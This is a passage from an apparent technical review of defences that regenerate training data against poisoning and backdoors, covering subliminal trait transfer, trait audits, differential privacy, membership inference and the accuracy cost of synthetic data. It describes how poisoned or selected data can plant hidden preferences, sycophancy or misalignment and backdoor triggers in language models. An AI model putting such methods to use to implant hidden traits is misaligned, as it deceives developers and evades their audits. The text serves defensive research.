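The argument from shared weights no longer applies if the rewriter and the student come from different model families. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when both derive from the same model, but transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover many subjects. In the paper's own tests, one model helped select pairs of better and worse answers from a real dataset. Training on these pairs made four unrelated models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the selection.

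Data can still be poisoned even if a student trained on it shows no sign of the trait. Two Llama models hardly changed their favourite animal after the usual training, yet Hu and colleagues could still recover the teacher's preference from the data. Two changes to the students' training then made the preference appear.

An unrelated generator is therefore a sensible precaution against traits of the generator itself, but it offers no obvious protection against a false claim or a natural pattern, which any faithful generator would keep. Changing the student's architecture doesn't stop Lee and colleagues' attack either. It still succeeded 85% to 96% of the time.

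### Auditing the data and the trained model

Hu and colleagues recovered the preference by searching for an instruction that would explain the data. If a model wrote answers $y$ to prompts $x$ under a hidden instruction, then that instruction should make the answers more probable than any other instruction $s$ does. The audit therefore looks for

$$\hat s=\arg\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\big],$$

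where $\theta_0$ are the weights of the original model. It first finds a list of numbers that works as an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences from models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable instruction naming the right animal. Seven common search methods never did. The researchers built all these datasets to contain a hidden trait, and a single instruction may reveal only the strongest effect in a more varied collection.

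Egan and colleagues examine the trained weights instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one suspect teacher, and look for a change that appears in all of them to nearly the same degree. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average change in the weights and $S$ as the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

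Suppose the trait has strengths of 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in three datasets, and a useful skill has strengths of 8, 2 and 5. The skill's average is five times the trait's, but its variance is 6, compared with only 0.02 for the trait. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill.

In tests with ten tasks, removing this direction eliminated the animal preference without harming task performance. Pushing the weights far in the opposite direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor can discover a trait without knowing what to look for. The tests used one model and data written entirely by the biased teacher. The method assumes that a trait shows up consistently across tasks, and Egan and colleagues haven't tried it on backdoors.

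Audits and repairs of image classifiers have had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, a standard check that searches a model for possible triggers, missed Xiang and colleagues' backdoor on all three datasets they tried. Lee and colleagues applied five repair methods to their poisoned models. One, which prunes unusually sensitive channels and needs no data, eliminated the local pattern, but none brought the whole-image pattern's success rate below 99.8% in the larger network.

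## Privacy: formal guarantees and audits

A defence that regenerates its training data could protect people's privacy in three ways. By design, it spares the developer from collecting more personal data, although a public generator has already learned from other people's photographs. The finished model might also reveal less about the people in the original dataset. Finally, the developer might be able to share the synthetic dataset while keeping the originals secret, as Struppek and colleagues proposed. The last two benefits need testing, because a variation made from one photograph or medical note may still identify its source.

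### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy turns "reveals little about any one person" into something a developer can prove. Take a randomised algorithm $\mathcal M$ that turns a dataset into a model or into another dataset. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $U$ of possible outputs,

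$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in U]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in U]+\delta .$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record, so nobody can reliably tell from the output whether that record was included. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that this limit fails. The calculations below set $\delta$ to zero.

A poisoned sample is also a record, so the same inequality limits poison. Let the bad outcome be a classifier that labels most stamped dogs "cat", and let $p$ be the probability that clean data produces one. Each poisoned record multiplies that probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with $k$ of them

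$$\Pr[\text{bad outcome}]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,p .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the attacker plants 10 records, the factor is $e^1\approx 2.7$, so a 1% chance becomes at most 2.7%. With 23 records the limit is 10%, and with 47 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor took 250 documents. A developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 to keep the limit at 2.7% for that many documents.

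A generator that faithfully reproduces every record can't meet a strict limit of this kind. Suppose two datasets of dog photographs are identical except that one also includes a photograph of a lorry. The generator's output will contain a lorry only for that dataset, so anyone can tell the two outputs apart, which isn't possible under a small $\varepsilon$.

Synthetic data can meet a formal privacy guarantee if the developer trains a generator privately on the dataset, then samples new records from the whole distribution, so that none corresponds to a particular original. A student trained on those records keeps the same guarantee as long as the developer doesn't go back to the original data. Distilling from a teacher that was trained on the suspect dataset without privacy protection would break that condition.

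### Mixing images and adding noise

In 2020, a scheme called InstaHide averaged private images and multiplied the result by a random mask. Its privacy claims had no sound proof behind them, and other researchers quickly broke it. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, replaced the mask with random noise. Each training image becomes

$$z=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i+\eta ,$$

the plain average of $m$ images plus Laplacian noise $\eta$ of scale $\sigma$. For $T$ such images they prove that $\varepsilon\le T/(m\sigma)$, so wider mixes and more noise both improve the guarantee.

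At the noise levels tested in the paper, the guarantee is too weak to matter. Even the paper's sharper formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 210 for 50,000 images, mixes of four and noise of 16 brightness levels out of 255. $e^{210}$ is so large that the guarantee rules out nothing, even for a single poisoned record. The theorem also assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so the total can reach 3,072. Rescaling the images to satisfy the assumption would shrink the noise with them and push $\varepsilon$ into the hundreds of millions.

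The method worked far better in practice than its guarantee. With MaxUp augmentation alone, the adaptive Gradient Matching attack succeeded 20% of the time, and adding noise of 16 levels stopped it completely. The poison changed pixels by at most 16 levels, so the noise may have masked it, much as it does in purification. Borgnia and colleagues observe that such defences tend to do better than their guarantees, which cover the worst case.

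The noise costs clean accuracy on top of the 5 or 6 points that four-image mixup and MaxUp already lose, but the 2021 paper shows how much only on graphs. (It also repeats the CutMix test over 20 pairs of classes. Attack success comes out at 7% with a tenth of the target class patched and 14% with all of it, well below the 2020 figures.)

### Private training on poisoned text

Differentially private training adds the noise to the learning steps and leaves the data alone. For each training example $i$, the algorithm computes the gradient $g_i$, the change to the model that this example calls for. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $c$ and adds noise to the sum over a batch $b$:

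$$\bar g=\frac{1}{|b|}\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/c)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2c^2I)\Big).$$

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, reasoned that a poisoned text conflicts with the model's predictions and so produces an unusually large gradient, which the limit on gradient size reduces. They poisoned less than 0.5% of three datasets, using the phrase "differential privacy" as the trigger in their main attack.

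With well-chosen settings, attack success fell below 5% in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, attack success fell from 94.9% to 0.8% and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. That result used the gradient limit without the noise, so it has no formal guarantee.

BERT, the largest of the three models, was harder to protect. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent. Attack success is net of the rate at which the same texts received the target label without the trigger.

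| Dataset | Limit only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.4 / 50.1 | 87.5 / 90.8 | 86.8 / 33.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 99.1 / 99.4 | 99.1 / 99.2 | 99.2 / 44.5 |
| Questions (TREC) | 92.8 / 95.1 | 87.2 / 80.2 | 87.4 / 30.8 |

Even with both steps, the attack succeeded at least about a third of the time. Training also took roughly 2.2 times as long. A developer would have to choose $c$ and $\sigma$ without being able to measure attack success, and the right choice varied a lot between datasets. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also reports that differential privacy is unstable and very sensitive to its settings, though it sometimes reduces leakage more than other methods.

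### What a trained model reveals

Auditors measure leakage by attacking the model. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's skin photograph, and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. If the training set included only melanoma patients, confirming that the photograph was in it reveals the patient's diagnosis. Auditors often report the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000, a rate at which random guessing would identify 0.1% of members.

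*Real-Fake* (2023) reported that a classifier trained on images from a diffusion model resisted such attacks better than one trained on the originals. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, audited the same method on CIFAR-10 and found a substantial leak. The generator was fine-tuned on the private images and made new images from individual originals, with the labels unchanged. Of these audits, this one is the closest to the Darmstadt defence.

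Zhao and Zhang ran the attack on 500 images that they had deliberately mislabelled. Models memorise such images strongly, so the images stand in for the records of the most exposed people in a dataset. An average over all records would hide the risk to those people. For each method, they trained 32 models and included each of the 500 images in the training data of 16 of them.

| Training | Test accuracy | Members identified |
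|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| On 20,000 selected originals | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| Distillation on artificial images | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| On synthetic copies of the originals | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Differentially private, less noise | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| Differentially private, more noise | 83.3% | 0.4% |

Synthetic copies leak much less than ordinary training does. But private training reached about the same accuracy as synthetic copies, with a thirtieth of the leakage and about a thousandth of the computing time.

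An attacker also plants mislabelled images, such as a dog labelled "cat", but adds a trigger. The 12.7% result therefore suggests that individual false labels can survive regeneration and reach the model. When the generator worked from text prompts alone, the attack did hardly better than guessing, because there was no private image whose false label could carry over. This result doesn't settle whether the generator had memorised the images themselves. Zhao and Zhang note that the generator is largely insensitive to wrong labels, so wrong labels may be a poor way to test for memorisation.

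The Darmstadt generator never trains on the suspect dataset, which removes one possible leak. But the teacher does, and distillation can pass on what the teacher has memorised. The audit still identified 43.4% of the members from a student trained only on artificial images. One of those images looked almost nothing like a particular private photograph, yet the teacher's raw scores for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. The Hello Kitty backdoor probably reached the Darmstadt student in a similar way. Nobody has run a membership audit on the Darmstadt defence.

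Privacy can also get worse if the developer keeps the real images and adds generated ones. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, trained classifiers on four generated images for every real one. The generated images came from text prompts, so they were samples from a whole distribution. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the share of real training images that one membership inference attack identified rose from 12% to 21.2%. Generated images share faint features that photographs lack, so the outnumbered real photographs become unusual and the model memorises them more.

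### Poison that increases leakage

An attacker can plant poison to expose other people's records, an idea that *Truth Serum* (2022) introduced. According to *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), poison can make membership inference and training data extraction easier even for records the attacker never touched, and poison in a language model's pretraining text can increase the personal information that leaks after fine-tuning.

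*TabPATE* (2026) measures the effect on a model that reads a table of examples as part of its input instead of training on them. It uses the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. Twenty mislabelled copies raised the average AUC from 0.73 to 0.96. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of members identified rose from 4.7% to 99.8% on a set of German credit records, but reached only 15% on a set of blood donors.

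A tampered generator can do similar damage. In the experiment with mixed images, Li, Kuang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to give the faces in one class a rare but natural-looking attribute. The attack then identified 26% of the real members, up from 4% with an untampered generator. Accuracy was higher than with real images alone, so the developer would have had no warning.

None of these experiments regenerated the poisoned data first. Mislabelled copies depend on their false labels, which image regeneration does not change, so there is little reason to expect regeneration to stop them. A method that also replaces the labels might do better.

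### Sharing the synthetic dataset

Auditing the finished model isn't enough if the dataset is also shared, because anyone who receives the dataset can inspect it directly. Zhao and Zhang found an example in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of artificial images. With one technique that starts from private images, membership inference on the resulting model identified only 1.5% of the members, but the artificial images looked almost exactly like the private ones.

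For text, *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone who knows three facts about a patient can find that patient's note in a released dataset. The notes came from medical exam questions. In one treatment, the language model GPT-4o removed personal details from each note and paraphrased the rest, so each result was a reworded copy of one record. The attacker still found the right note 61% to 80% of the time, depending on which facts they had, compared with 90% to 92% for untouched notes.

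In another treatment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on all the notes and used it to write new ones. This is closer to sampling from a whole distribution, but the prompt for each new note included the exam question and answer that belonged to an original note. The table shows how much of the original information the attack recovered and how often a language model answered the exam questions correctly from the released notes.

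| Released notes | Information recovered | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85% | 69% |
| Paraphrased copies | 67% | 67% |
| New notes, no formal guarantee | 48% | 61% |
| New notes, $\varepsilon=1{,}024$ | 10% | 42% |
| New notes, $\varepsilon=3$ | 8% | 41% |
| No notes at all | – | 44% |

Paraphrasing kept nearly all of the notes' usefulness, but also most of the information that identifies the patient. The differentially private notes protected patients well but were slightly less useful than no notes at all for answering the questions. One described a man with no abnormalities on examination, then listed tenderness throughout the back and a mass in the abdomen. A stronger generator than GPT-2 might write better notes under the same guarantee. An $\varepsilon$ of 1,024 gives no meaningful theoretical guarantee, so the protection in that row is only an empirical result, and a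 better attack might defeat it.

On a second dataset, of conversations with a chatbot, the fine-tuned model wrote new conversations without any particular original as input. The attack recovered 17% of the information, compared with 62% from paraphrased copies. Sampling from the whole distribution seems considerably safer than paraphrasing each record, though it isn't safe by itself.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well synthetic text reveals which texts a model was trained on in *The Canary's Echo*. They planted marked texts, called canaries, in film reviews and news articles, repeating each one 12 times. They fine-tuned a language model on this data and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. When the canaries were ordinary texts, membership inference from the synthetic text alone reached an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. With access to the model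 itself, it reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

The model rarely copied a canary's wording. Four-word sequences from a canary were about equally rare in the synthetic text whether or not the canary had been in the training set. The attack relied on slight shifts in which words followed each other, so a search for copied sentences would have missed the leak. Very improbable canaries had almost no effect on the synthetic text because the model, although it had memorised them, was unlikely to generate anything similar. A nonsense trigger such as "BadMagic" might disappear for the same reason if a developer sampled new text instead of paraphrasing the original data.

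A stronger audit from Google recovered more. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails from the energy company Enron, adding 3,000 canaries repeated ten times each. They then trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails sampled from the first, so that faint traces spread over many emails could add up in its weights (something similar may happen in subliminal learning). Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the second model could in some cases complete the next ten. The attack was still much weaker than one with access to the original model, so releasing only the synthetic emails protected the data significantly. The canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, and a real email that appears only once would be harder to recover.

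Sharing synthetic data also passes any poison on to people who are less able to find it. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in three tables of personal data before training generators on them. Neural networks trained on the synthetic tables lost 2.9% of their accuracy on average when 10% of the labels were false, and 44% when half were. Recipients can't compare the synthetic table with the original, because the synthetic one was made to keep the original private.

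## Measuring the accuracy lost by training on synthetic copies

Training on regenerated images usually lowers clean accuracy, but published figures for the drop are hard to compare because researchers measure it against different baseline models. The Darmstadt experiment includes enough runs to separate the causes of the drop.

### The same defence against three baselines

The comparison needs three models. The first is the clean-data baseline, trained normally on unpoisoned images. The second is trained with the full defence on the same images, and the third with the full defence on the suspect dataset. Struppek and colleagues measured all three for the checkerboard square on ImageNette, along with an undefended model trained on the poisoned images.

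| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 82.75% |
| Clean | Variations with distillation | 81.07% |
| Poisoned | Variations with distillation | 79.11% |
| Poisoned | Ordinary | 80.31% |

The total loss has two parts:

$$\underbrace{82.75-79.11}_{3.64}=\underbrace{(82.75-81.07)}_{1.68}+\underbrace{(81.07-79.11)}_{1.96}.$$

The 1.68-point loss comes from replacing real images with synthetic ones, since neither of the first two models was trained on poisoned images. The other 1.96 points are lost only when a tenth of the images have a trigger and a false label.

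The defended model loses 1.20 points of accuracy when compared only with the undefended poisoned model, which is a third of the total loss. The poisoned model is an easy baseline because the poison has already lowered its accuracy by 2.44 points.

The relevant figure depends on the decision the developer faces. A developer who knows the data is poisoned and can't replace it loses 1.20 points of accuracy by using the defence. One who uses it as a precaution on data that turns out to be clean loses 1.68 points. Training on a trusted copy of the dataset, if one existed, would recover the full 3.64 points.

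The other four triggers in the main test show the same pattern. On ImageNet-100, where only 1% of the images were poisoned, the undefended models lost little or no accuracy, so the choice of baseline matters less. With the checkerboard trigger, the accuracy loss is 2.80 points relative to the poisoned model. Relative to the clean-data baseline, it is either 2.80 or 3.22 points, because the paper gives two values for that baseline.

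These differences are small. ImageNette has 3,925 test images, so 1.68 points is 66 images. Each figure also comes from a single training run. A developer with a suspect dataset could measure only the 1.20-point difference, and would need correctly labeled test images to do so.

### How well synthetic images replace real ones

Some accuracy is lost to compression, before the generator redraws anything. Many diffusion models, including Versatile Diffusion, work on a compressed version of an image, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compressed and decoded 100,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes without generating anything in between. Classifiers trained on the decoded images scored 69.7% to 70.6% on real test photographs, compared with 73.0% for one trained on the originals. The loss was greatest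 for fine texture. When the classifiers saw only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%.

Training on images generated from scratch loses far more accuracy. The same group prompted public image generators with only the name of each class, then trained classifiers on the output.

| Generator | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on new synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
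| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer generators make better-looking pictures but worse training data. They tend to produce a narrow range of attractive images, often with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. A classifier learns to sort these images easily but then fails on ordinary photographs. The last column shows why a developer can't judge the result with synthetic test images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) makes the same point with a classifier deliberately trained to be right on synthetic images and wrong on real ones.

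Struppek and colleagues expected that progress in image generation would soon solve the difficulties with specialised images. The table gives reason to doubt this, but their defence gives the generator a description of each photograph, which contains much more information than a class name. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used detailed captions of real photographs, the newer generators produced more varied images, and classifiers trained on those images were better, although texture hardly improved.

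*Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen, 2026) comes closer to the Darmstadt method. It trains a generator on 130,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and guides it with a numerical description of each image. The descriptions come from DINOv2, an existing image network, so this method also relies on outside training.

| Training data | Clean accuracy |
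|---|---|
| Real images | 77.26% |
| One synthetic image per real one | 69.40% |
| Four synthetic images per real one | 79.26% |
| Real images with mixup | 81.58% |
| Real images plus two synthetic images for each | 82.22% |

With one synthetic image per original, accuracy falls by almost eight points, close to the loss the Darmstadt group found on ImageNette without a teacher. With four, accuracy is two points higher than with the real images. That comparison also depends on the baseline, because mixup raises the accuracy from training on real images to 81.58% without a generator.

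### More variations, harder images and mixed data

The Darmstadt group made only one variation per image. Making several might recover some accuracy, but each extra variation could also preserve the trigger, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Extra synthetic images help less and less as their number grows. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on synthetic images alone. Whenever accuracy stopped improving, they generated new images that the classifier found difficult. At each denoising step, they changed the generator's noise estimate $\epsilon$ to

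$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon+\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the unfinished image $x_t$, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the process favours images that leave the classifier unsure. This gave higher accuracy than 13 million ordinary synthetic images while using a tenth as many. But the method checks accuracy on real validation images with trusted labels, which a developer with a suspect dataset may not have.

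Another approach is to generate a large pool and keep the most useful images. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* that generators produce too many typical examples of a class. Their method favours synthetic images that resemble the real ones but differ from the most typical pictures. It needed up to 40% fewer synthetic images to match real data. In a suspect dataset, some of the unusual real images could be poisoned, so this selection might bring back traces of a trigger.

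Mixing real and synthetic images often gives the best accuracy, as in the last row of the ImageNet table above. But if the real images come straight from the suspect dataset, every trigger stays in the training set, so mixing doesn't protect the model. Keeping the images classified as clean, as DataElixir does, is safer, but it depends on detecting the poisoned images.

Very light regeneration can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *DiffAug* (2024), Sastry, Dumpala and Oore added a random amount of noise to ImageNet images and removed it in a single step. Accuracy fell from 76.15% to 75.95% for one type of classifier and from 83.71% to 83.59% for another. They designed the method to make classifiers more robust, not to remove poison. The amount of noise is random, so some copies are nearly identical to their originals and would still show a white square.

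### Rare classes and medical images

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at the cases that matter most. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise blood clots in the lungs from single CT slices. One group of ten trained on 38,000 real slices and another on 38,000 synthetic ones. The test set had 1,000 real slices with a clot and 3,000 without.

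| Training data | Accuracy | Clots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.1% | 55 | 1,020 |
| Synthetic | 74.4% | 99 | 927 |

The synthetic data raised accuracy by 1.3 points but nearly doubled the number of missed clots. Part of the change comes from the threshold for reporting a clot, which the researchers set separately for each kind of training data. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.872 to 0.862.

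The loss was larger on scans from another hospital, which the generator had never trained on. There the AUC fell from 0.928 with real training data to 0.872 with synthetic data, and a half-real, half-synthetic set gave 0.916. The generator had learned from other chest scans, so a general-purpose one like Versatile Diffusion might do worse, but Thalhammer and colleagues did not test one.

Generators also perform poorly on small datasets of unusual images. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) used seven generative methods to enlarge a set of 362 photographs of simulated injuries. None consistently beat AugMix, a standard method that distorts and blends existing images. On a larger set of photographs of welds, AugMix reached an average recall of 80.5% over the two classes, compared with 75.4% to 77.8% for five generative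 methods. The method most like the Darmstadt one, which guides the generator with features of a reference image, reached 75.7%.

One reason is that the generated images were too easy to classify. Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 good images from each of several methods and tested them with classifiers trained on real photographs. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs. The synthetic images mostly showed clean, typical injuries, without the dirt, poor light and awkward camera angles of the originals.

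Some classes lose more accuracy than others. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) replaced half the training images with generated ones. Classes recognized by their surroundings improved, while those recognized by fine visual detail, including rare ones, got worse. Fine-grained categories such as aircraft models have a similar problem because two models may differ only in small details. In *Beyond Objects* (2025), an aircraft classifier trained with 100 synthetic images per type reached 25.2% accuracy when it also had one real photograph per type, and 80.5% when it had sixteen.

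The effect also depends on the classifier. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) compared training on real and synthetic photographs of children with rare diseases. Synthetic images raised accuracy from 9.9% to 13.3% for one network and lowered it from 15.9% to 11.5% for another.

Adding synthetic images to real ones can help rare classes. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), this raised one network's average accuracy per class from 87.2% to 89.2%. But a different mix of images gave the highest overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the wrong mix for the rare classes. Struppek and colleagues report only overall accuracy, on datasets of everyday objects and animals, so some classes may have lost more than the 3.64 points they measured.

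### Repeated training on generated images

If each new generator learns from the output of the last, errors build up and the images become less varied, a process called *model collapse*. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, repeated this cycle on CIFAR-10, replacing the whole training set with generated images each time. When they started with 32,768 real images, the early generators produced new images, but after several rounds the generators could only copy their training images. When they started with 1,024, even the first generator copied its training images.

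The speed depends on how much fresh real data enters each round. Suppose each round of training adds an error of at most $e$, and a share $\alpha$ of the training data is fresh. With $d_k$ as the distance between the generated images and the real distribution after $k$ rounds,

$$d_{k+1}\le(1-\alpha)\,d_k+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k\le e\big[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\big]\le\frac{e}{\alpha}.$$

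With 10% fresh data, the distance never exceeds $10e$, but without fresh data, its upper bound grows by $e$ every round. This setting is a simplified version of the one in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026).

A defence that regenerates a dataset once has $k=1$, so error does not build up over repeated rounds. A single round can still matter, since the eight-point loss in the ImageNet experiment came from one. The Darmstadt method never starts the cycle, because its generator does not train on the suspect dataset. Training a generator on a small suspect dataset carries a different risk in the first round, because a generator that copies its training images may also copy their triggers.

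Collapse becomes a concern if people keep regenerating a shared synthetic dataset or train new generators on it. The usual remedy, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains, is to keep adding real data, but this developer lacks real data it can trust. Shi and colleagues cite work arguing that collapse is usually too slow to matter in practice. They reply that this is true of the overall spread of the images, but that quality and diversity decline quickly.

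### Time and computing

The Darmstadt generator takes about one second per image, so making four variations of each of the 1.28 million training images in the full ImageNet collection would take one processor about two months. The work is easy to split across processors, but training the teacher and the student would take additional time.

Collecting real images can be even slower. Zhang and colleagues got 8 to 16 usable photographs from about four hours of staging injuries. At that rate, 2,000 photographs would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Each generator they ran themselves produced at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of processor time, though the images did not reliably help.

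In another large run, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (*Poisoned-MRAG*, 2025) purified 335,135 images in about 23 hours on four A100 processors, which again comes to about one second of processor time per image. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.70 even without an attack.

The purified pictures were part of a collection that an AI system searches for relevant pictures and text when it answers a question about an image. They weren't a training set, and nobody trained a classifier on them. The drop shows that purification can damage useful detail, but it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a newly trained model would lose. The test was probably also small. Nearly all the accuracy figures in the main tests are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions, so the drop may amount to six answers.

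Purification lowered the success rate by 66 percentage points for an attack that used faintly altered images. It lowered the success rate of another attack by only four points, because that attack paired an unaltered picture with false text.
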